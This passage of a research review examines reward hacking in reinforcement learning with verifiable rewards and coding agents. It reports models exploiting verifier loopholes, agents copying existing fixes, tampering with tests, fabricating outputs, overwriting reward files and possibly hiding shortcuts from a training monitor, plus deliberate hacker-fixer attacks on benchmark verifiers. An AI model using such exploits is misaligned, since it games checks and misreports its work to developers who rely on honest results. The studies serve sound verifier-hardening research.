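A trigger also has to earn the reward reliably. When "python" earned it only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. Correct answers then received twice as much reward on average as wrong ones containing the word, whereas at 100% both received the same.

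The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained models performed. In one test, the verifier accepted any number slightly above or below the right answer. Restricting it to errors in one direction reduced false positives but made the trained models worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the models towards systematic over- or underestimates.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. In both cases the rejections only delayed learning.

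Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step made the plateaus temporary. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step, and even then the models generally kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, whereas Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a loophole that models found on their own. Each task describes some trains and their carriages and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red carriage". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual verifier applies the proposed rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right labels. A model can pass this check by listing the labels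 ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound") without explaining them.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues gave every train and carriage a new name and left colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of names doesn't. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. However, it would miss a "rule" that identified each train by its particular combination of colours.

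GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 did so on only 4 of all 1,000 tasks, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. Some lists looked like rules, for example by defining an eastbound train as one with any of several named carriages. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and more than 80 at the highest. The researchers attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open OLMo models are better evidence. OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13.

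The strongest evidence comes from two training runs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and differed only in the verifier. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run that used renamed tasks for the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

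### Predicting the damage before training

Egashira and colleagues concluded that a verifier's average error rate isn't enough to predict what training will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues looked for a better measure. They used programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them, and its true score depended on citing all of those features and no others.

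One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. Training a model against it brought the proxy score to 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight features where three were enough. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871. Another verifier checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Almost every answer soon passed, and on 137 of 150 steps the model had nothing to learn from.

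Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each verifier pairs of prepared explanations of known quality and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The sufficiency verifier did so for 21% of pairs and the decision-only verifier for 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. They also measured whether each verifier scored too generously or too strictly. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow, but didn't reliably predict its size. Training with the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied and in three runs was too small to distinguish from chance. The method also requires examples of known quality, which are easy to produce for access rules but much harder for open-ended work.

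### Whether imperfect rewards are good enough

Some studies conclude that training tolerates a great deal of verifier error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with a fixed probability. The average score stayed within one point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, and a loss of nearly three points at 20% was still plausible. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) found that another Qwen model reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when results were reversed for 40% of questions in training, against 75.9% without errors.

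The J factor explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the verdicts in a group negates every advantage, so reversing 20% of groups leaves the average signal at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its clean strength, which is also the value of J. Flipping the verdicts on individual answers disturbs the ranking within a group, and a 10% rate of such errors lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that the experiment does not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter AI judge, the score it gave kept rising while the true score peaked early at 0.704 and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model reached 0.871.

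*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Earlier research had reported that a model trained on an entirely wrong answer key came within 5% of one trained on the right key. Zhu and Kang rechecked the wrong key and found that at least 16% of its answers were correct. They removed those answers and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which then scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with a clean key, and about the same as when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than ordinary GRPO.

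The wrong answers in this key were mistakes the same model had made. On each affected question, the verifier therefore rejected every correct answer and always rewarded a wrong one that the model was already inclined to give. Human errors also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected mistakes in 62% of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the uncorrected examples than on the corrected ones.

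Persistent errors do not always do as much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 MBPP exercises, using either the original tests, about three per exercise, or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests are the ones whose false positives limited repeated sampling. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, they gave a training reward 8.37 points higher than the extra tests did, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new exercises. A preplanned statistical analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points from training with the original tests.

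Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About half were wrong, and most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs. The share of such programs among those rewarded did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise gets no reward on the next, so the model had no general trick to learn. These results are only partly reassuring, because the models had just 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and training improved their results on new exercises by less than 3 points, which left little room for a large difference to appear.

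In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that separating the types of error resolves most of the disagreement. Random errors mainly slow learning. False positives that the policy can trigger lead to a plateau or collapse, as with "python", or with AI judges that approve any answer that begins with a certain stock phrase. Systematic errors tied to particular questions, which the policy therefore can't trigger at will, either reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. On this account, Plesner and Lv studied random errors, Zhu and Kang studied errors tied to particular questions, and neither side's results apply to errors that a model can exploit.

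Differences in training methods explain some of the remaining conflict. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, far more than in the studies that report tolerance. Gupta and Joshi point out that this experiment used a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, and omitted clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. Some results remain unexplained. For example, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verifier's verdicts on 30% of questions, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

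The survey's evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most tasks were mathematical. This matters because Qwen models can respond unusually to bad rewards. In one experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree over whether memorisation, the training algorithm or the model's existing ability explains the gains.

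Gupta and Joshi also warn that several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of model and judge. They compare the direction of effects across studies but not their size, because the studies use different models, budgets and standards of correctness. Their distinction between random and systematic errors comes from one controlled study, the arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues. Only seven studies have tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

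## Software tests as the reward for coding agents

Most of the training experiments described so far used arithmetic, logic puzzles or short programming exercises. Developers also train agents to repair real software, where the reward usually comes from tests that a project's programmers wrote for their own purposes. The errors in these tests are accidental, and nobody knows in advance what they are.

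### How a bug fix becomes a training task

Public software projects keep a record of their problems and repairs. Someone reports an issue, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a maintainer reviews it and merges it into the project. In one issue for Django, a framework for building websites, someone asked for a new way to pass a password to a database program, through an environment variable (a named piece of text that one program passes to another). The tests for the merged change set the password to "secret" and checked that it arrived.

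*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns such records into training tasks automatically. A program splits the merged change into the fix and its tests, and restores the project to its state before the fix. It then builds an isolated environment where the old code runs, and adds a script that runs the tests and reports whether they pass. The team uses a task only if the script reports a fail on the old code and a pass once the program adds the merged fix. The agent receives the issue text and the old code, edits the code, and earns the reward only if the script reports a pass.

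SWE-bench, the benchmark of real bug reports whose smaller version appeared in the sampling experiments, works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task has two groups of tests, both hidden from the agent. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the merged fix, so passing these tests indicates that the agent's patch (a set of edits) resolves the issue. The second group passes both before and after the fix, so a failure here indicates that the patch has broken another part of the program.

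### Wrong patches that pass

All this shows only that the tests distinguish the old code from the merged fix. An agent's patch creates a third version of the program, which may pass the tests even if it is wrong. In the Django example, environment variables can hold only text, so the merged fix converts the password to text before storing it in one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 agent-written patches that left out this conversion and would fail on a password stored as a number. All 25 passed because the tests used only text passwords.

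Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for fairness. They then rechecked 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The researchers found that their tests for 53 tasks wrongly required details of the merged fix that a correct alternative could lack, and they revised those tests. The revised tests still account for 501 of the rejections, and excluding these lowers the rejection rate to about 15%.

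An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), gave a lower estimate. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% failed. They also used a language model to write tests to distinguish agents' patches from the merged fixes, and found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because an issue may allow several behaviours. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong, and estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

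Both studies examined patches that agents had written while trying to solve the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead measured how often deliberate attempts to get a wrong patch accepted succeeded. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass the tests. At least one patch passed on 14 tasks, or about 28.5%. The model succeeded on nine of these in the first round and on the other five after seeing the logs of its failed attempts. With one attempt per task, the same method succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments.

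The 28.5% is a rough figure. With a sample of 49, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 18% and 42%, and all the tasks came from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Rajan regards the figure as a minimum, since a different attacker might break more tasks. However, running the tests confirms only that a patch passes. Rajan relies on the model having followed its instructions to make the patch wrong, and describes no separate check that it did.

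### Whether weak tests raise scores

Weak tests would matter less if agents rarely wrote wrong patches that passed them. Rajan therefore used the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified to compare each submission's pass rate on the 14 weak tasks with its pass rate on the other 35. On average, submissions scored 25.64 points higher on the weak tasks. Comparing only tasks in the same difficulty band reduced the gap to 14.14 points (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

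The interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the 134 submissions as independent. All of them attempted the same 49 tasks, so a single unusually easy task among the 14 would raise the gap for nearly every submission. The width of the interval implies that the gap for one submission has a standard error of about 14 points, which is as large as the effect. Averaging over agents that tend to pass and fail the same tasks removes much less of this uncertainty than averaging over independent submissions would.

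The difficulty bands are also coarse. They come from developers' estimates of how long a fix would take, which OpenAI collected when it created SWE-bench Verified. Of the 500 tasks, 196 are in the band for under 15 minutes and 259 are in the band for 15 minutes to an hour. Tasks in the same band can differ a good deal in difficulty, and the weak ones may simply be easier.

Overly strict tests could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of all audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not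 appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

Tests like these also reject most patches that are deliberately wrong, so Rajan's audit would probably count the tasks that use them as robust. Low scores on those tasks would then produce a gap even if no agent had ever passed with a wrong patch. Rajan cites the 59.4% figure as evidence for the same conclusion as the audit, but it mostly measures the opposite error, false negatives.

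The comparison therefore shows that, among these 49 tasks, agents scored higher on those with weak tests, but not how much of the gap is due to wrong patches. Measuring that would require checking the patches that passed on the 14 tasks with weak tests. The gap also doesn't show that agents were gaming the tests. The agents couldn't see the tests, and many of the wrong patches that pass may be honest mistakes, like the missing conversion in Django.

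After its audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests cover too little. In a review by AI agents under human supervision, that share was 4.1%.

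### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the code's maintainers. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how often this happens. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

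The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted ones.

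Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which makes them ordinary false positives. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which is a specification gap because the tests do not measure style. METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not hold for models from late 2026. The specification gap still matters for training, because a tidy patch and a messy one get the same reward if tests alone determine it.

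### Filtering out faulty tasks

According to *The Verification Horizon*, a verifier should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier uses few enough resources to run on the huge number of attempts that training requires. A faithful one gives verdicts that reflect what the user really wants. A robust one stays accurate on unusual or adversarial outputs and as the agent improves. Tests are scalable, and the Qwen Team tried to make them more faithful by discarding faulty tasks and more robust by monitoring how agents pass them.

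The team used its AI judge to find faulty tasks. The judge assesses separately whether an instruction is clear and whether the tests match it, and it works inside each task's environment, where it can read files and run commands. Some tasks had obvious faults. One task's entire instruction was "do-while loop", and its tests also required an operator that the instruction did not mention. Another instruction referred to comments in a private Slack channel. In a third task, the expected output contained a typo, so a correctly spelled message would fail.

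The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Given worked examples and the merged fix, the judge scored 91 out of 100 for judging whether instructions were clear and 81 for judging whether the tests matched them. Faulty tasks were much more common among tasks the agent never solved, so a low pass rate doesn't by itself show that a task is hard. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

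### Shortcuts in the record of actions

Tests check only the finished code, so they cannot distinguish a repair the agent worked out from one it copied. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and blocked internet access for tasks that did not need it. It then ran an automated review of every command, file and edit in the agent's training attempts, looking for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour, several of which could appear in one attempt.

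| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving an existing fix | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Searching outside sources for details of the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Shaping the patch around how grading works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
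| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing test settings or the environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Attempts in which the agent retrieved an existing fix passed about 12 percentage points more often than average, while those in which it tampered with the tests or their settings passed 13 to 19 points less often. The team concludes that its precautions had removed most of the benefit of tampering, but that copying existing fixes still helped agents pass.

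The associations in the table are weak and do not establish causation. An agent may start changing tests because it is already stuck, and fixes may be easiest to find for well-known bugs that it could have repaired anyway. The categories are also broad. The team's example of interfering with the tests is an agent that added a file to the test folder to reproduce a bug. Programmers normally do this, although the agent had been instructed to leave the tests alone.

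Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Training with a monitor

The Qwen Team responded by adding a monitor to the training process. It compares the complete record of each attempt with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the merged code. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent attempts, giving priority to those that passed or set off the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new tricks to the list.

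The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, then tested both on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. It counts a pass as clean if the monitor finds no shortcut in the attempt. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, and its last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of all attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
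| Shortcut flagged, whether or not the tests passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed cleanly | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

In the run without the monitor, the clean pass rate fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. This can happen because a copied fix earns the same reward as a genuine repair, so if copying succeeds more often, training makes it more common. Each time copying replaces debugging in a successful attempt, the clean pass rate falls but the overall rate stays the same. By the end of training, more than half of this model's passes on SWE-bench Verified involved a flagged shortcut. The model may still have been able to debug as well as before, since copying whenever it could would produce the same curve.

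For the same reason, the 20-point rise in clean passes doesn't mean the monitored model was 20 points better at repairing bugs. Among attempts with no flagged shortcut, about 65% passed without the monitor and 61% with it. This comparison is imperfect, since the unmonitored model may have taken its shortcuts on harder tasks, but it gives no sign that monitoring improved debugging. The gain seems to come mainly from tasks on which the monitored model attempted an ordinary repair and the unmonitored one took a shortcut.

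### Who decides that a pass is clean

The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts during training and to judge which passes were clean afterwards. It reports no human check of the monitor's decisions, no second monitor not used in training, and no estimate of how many shortcuts the monitor missed or how many innocent actions it flagged. Penalising the shortcuts a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide them. The fall in flagged shortcuts from 37.76% to 1.31% could therefore reflect honest work, better concealment or both.

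The overall pass rate offers some indirect evidence, because it comes from the tests, not the monitor. If the model had kept copying fixes in ways the monitor missed, its pass rate would probably have stayed close to 69%. It fell to 61%, which suggests that at least some of the copying stopped. However, the penalty could also have lowered the pass rate by making the model avoid legitimate searches.

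A more direct check would be to test both models with no internet access and no project history, so that they had nothing to copy. The team blocked internet access in a separate experiment, in which agents built complete projects, but reports no such test for these two models. "Clean" also describes only how an agent arrived at its patch, and these benchmarks accept some wrong patches, so a clean pass can still be wrong.

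### A judge that operates the web page

Tests are less useful for web pages, which have to look right and respond properly when people use them. The team first tried an AI judge that read a page's source code, looked at screenshots and scored it against a checklist of about 26 items. Its ranking of eight models was similar to people's, but it agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used static judges like this one as a training reward, models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code.

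The team's interactive judge uses the page before scoring it. A planning model lists a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and a second model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. When this judge provided the reward, test scores rose higher than with the static judges, and the code did not keep growing. In another experiment, the team had a model write four versions of each page and trained it on those the interactive judge selected. This raised the model's score on a benchmark with human graders from 78 to 84. This is stronger evidence than the clean pass rate because the final score did not come from the verifier used in training.

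### Whether any fixed reward can last

The team argues that the verifier and the agent must develop together, because it believes no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve. It describes two ways a reward can fail: the agent may learn to exploit errors in the reward, or the reward may saturate, so that nearly every attempt scores well and the agent has nothing left to learn from. Even a perfect verifier's reward saturates if the tasks are too easy, and in that case harder tasks would solve the problem without any change to the verifier.

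The experiments only partly support the claim about exploitation. The run without the monitor and the web-page run with a static judge both show a fixed reward failing. But in each case the team compared a weaker verifier with a better one, not a fixed verifier with one that kept changing. The team doesn't report training one model with the original list of patterns and another with the growing list, which it needed to do to show that the updates mattered. It also describes no updates to the interactive judge during the training run in which that judge performed well.

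Changing a verifier can also make it worse. For agents that build complete projects, the team developed an AI evaluator and revised its instructions several times. Early on, the evaluator often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to grade, or excused failed tests. From the first revision to the fourth, the rate at which it picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision added more detailed rules, and the rate fell to 59.6%.

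Real users come closer to a verifier that changes along with the agent, since they react to whatever it does. The team collected 125,528 conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had an AI model label the engineers' replies as approving, disapproving or neutral. One training method used these labels to steer the model away from behaviour that users had rejected. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. But the conversations were recorded beforehand, so the feedback did not change as the model improved.

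The team also cites Rice's theorem (1953) in support. It implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a perfect verifier for arbitrary programs, but not a reliable verifier for a particular task, especially one that may reject any program it cannot analyse. The theorem also doesn't show whether a verifier becomes less reliable as agents improve.

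Zhang's experiment with short programming exercises is a small counterexample, because the models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. But each error in that experiment was tied to one exercise, whereas looking up a fix works on any task whose solution is online. The Qwen results therefore give developers good reason to expect agents to find general shortcuts that nobody has blocked, and developers should keep looking for them. These results don't establish that every fixed reward must eventually fail.

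Developers can also specify a task more completely before any agent attempts it. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) presents 69 long programming tasks in which the instructions and the verifier come from the same source wherever possible. In one task, an agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua and updates it from version 5.1 to 5.5, and the verifier uses Lua's official test suites. Sharing a source makes the tests much less likely to contradict the instructions, but it did not make the verifiers secure. When the researchers attacked early versions, they found that a background process could produce a pass by overwriting the reward file.

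## Attacking a benchmark's verifiers in order to repair them

Developers can look for a verifier's weaknesses by attacking it themselves, as the Multi-step SWE researchers did. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal et al., June 2026) automates both the attack and the repair. The aim is hardening, which means changing a verifier or its environment so that known exploits and similar ones no longer pass.

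### Tasks that agents can pass without solving

Zhong and colleagues first measured how common the problem is. They gathered 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works through a command line, for example to configure a server or repair a script. They gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with an added instruction to pass the verifier without doing the work. The models could not read the verifier's code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

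A model told to cheat may still solve the task honestly, so an AI judge read the 4,848 attempts that passed and classified 75% of them as hacks. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms. The audit shows that agents can hack a task, but not how often they would without being told to.

The exact share of hackable tasks differs between counts. Some of the benchmarks overlap, and *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the resulting dataset, counts 1,860 distinct tasks, of which 331 are hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later put the number of hackable tasks at 409, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the count rose from 13 in the June paper to 47.

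Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 successful hacks into classes. One hack can belong to several, and the table shows six of the eleven.

| Class of exploit | Share of hacks |
|---|---|
| Submitting work that passes the tests but has no real logic | 62% |
| Fabricating the expected output | 29% |
| Meeting the letter of the instruction but not its purpose | 23% |
| Reading the verifier or an unprotected answer | 15% |
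| Replacing software that the verifier relies on | 12% |
| Faking a measured quantity, such as running time | 6% |

In one task, an agent had to write a script that assesses disk health from diagnostic data. Its script ignored the data and relied on words in the names of the test files. Another task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents found three unrelated ways to pass the verifier without creating one, so blocking any one of them would have left the other two open.

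Developers could try to catch hacks afterwards instead of repairing the verifier. Bercovich and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 full records of hacks and honest runs, including the agents' reasoning. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks. When it saw only the agents' actions and their results, it caught 44%.

### A round of attack and repair

The hacker–fixer loop gives three roles to language models. A hacker attacks the verifier, a fixer patches it, and a solver attempts the task honestly. Before the loop starts, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. Each round then has three steps:

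1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts and sees summaries of the ones that failed. If all three fail, the loop labels the task robust against this hacker and stops.
2. The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If the hacker in fact solved the task, the fixer can mark the attempt as legitimate and leave the verifier alone.
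3. The solver attempts the task once against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure for another try.

The next attack targets the patched verifier, so a hacker that relied on one weakness has to look for another. The loop runs for at most ten rounds.

### Why the loop needs a solver

A fixer could stop every attack by making the verifier reject everything, and neither the fixer nor the hacker would necessarily notice. Something close to this happened by accident in the tests on KernelBench, where an agent has to write a faster version of a standard calculation for a graphics processor (GPU). The agent's score is the reference program's running time divided by the running time of the agent's program.

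To save resources, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with each task's reference solution. The reference solution never uses the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions present it as the usual approach. The fixer disabled this function while blocking some exploits, and the loop accepted the change because the reference solution still passed. The final verifier blocked every attack in the researchers' test set, but it also rejected all of the roughly 100 honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

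In one round, the fixer happened to test its work with a custom program, found that the patch was too broad and narrowed it. A later update from other tasks restored the broad version. After the run, the researchers showed the fixer model an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The relaxed verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked every attack in the test set.

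### Reading the verifier and sharing patches

During training or evaluation, an agent normally sees the task and its working environment but not the verifier's code. Zhong and colleagues let their hacker read the code to compensate for using a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. On one KernelBench task, the hacker found that because the score is a ratio, it could raise it by slowing down the reference program instead of speeding up its own. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by attackers without the code found this exploit. The hacker loses access to the code after the eighth round, so that the last rounds test the verifier under realistic conditions.

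The other addition is a shared store of patches. Tasks in a benchmark often use the same evaluation code, and separate fixers would otherwise solve the same problem many times. A fixer can add any patch that applies beyond its own task, and the fixers on other tasks then copy it into their verifiers. On KernelBench, the store received 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for the benchmark's first task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none that its own fixer had written.

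### Results on two benchmarks

The researchers tested the hardened verifiers with models stronger than the one that had built the defences. In some attacks, the model received a description of an exploit that others had published, while in fresh attacks it had to find its own. The table shows the share of attempts that passed.

| Type of attempt | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
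|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Fresh attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Fresh attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| Honest attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, square matrix multiplication, and from the relaxed verifier. An attack counted as successful only if the verifier reported a speedup of at least 12 times, so smaller faked speedups would not appear in the results. Progress was uneven across rounds. With the same relaxation, the second-round verifier accepted 2% of Gemini's fresh attacks, the fifth-round verifier accepted 61%, and those from the eighth round onwards accepted none.

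The Terminal-Bench figures cover 77 tasks. On each task, Gemini tried each of eight known exploits once and made three fresh attacks. At least one of the fresh attacks succeeded on 56% of tasks before hardening and 30% afterwards.

The difference arises mainly because all 100 KernelBench tasks in the study use one verifier, which compiles the program, compares its output with the reference and measures its running time. A hundred fixers were in effect repairing the same code. Each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, and the tasks share only the code that sets up and launches them, so a patch that protects one task's answers usually doesn't help another.

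Some Terminal-Bench tasks cannot be repaired by changing the tests. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Inside the task's container (an isolated environment for running programs), this looks the same as ordinary deletion. The eight known exploits were difficult to block because they all interfere with software that the verifier depends on, and the agent and the verifier worked in the same container.

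Patches can even help an attacker. When the fixers shared patches but the hacker could not read the verifier, known exploits succeeded slightly more often after hardening (56%) than before (52%). Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added new code for these exploits to interfere with, and that the fixers had not added a defence against this type of attack because the hacker had never found it.

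### Moving the verifier out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, changed the order of work so that their system isolates the verifier before any attack. The system moves the verifier into a separate container and copies across only the files needed for grading. The fixer can later change which files are copied. A patch must also pass three checks: a review of whether it changes the task, a replay of earlier honest solutions, and a new attempt by a solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution.

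The researchers tested whether today's weaker models can prepare verifiers for stronger ones, an approach they call weak-to-strong hardening. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened the Terminal-Bench verifiers, and GPT-5.6-Terra hardened those of KernelBench. Three stronger models then attacked the hardened verifiers. The table gives the attack success rates of one of these models, Claude Opus 5, broken down by the information it had.

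| Benchmark and attacker's knowledge | Original | Verifier isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, task only | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Terminal-Bench, known exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench, verifier's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| KernelBench, task only | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| KernelBench, known exploits | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| KernelBench, verifier's code | 98% | 93% | 81% |

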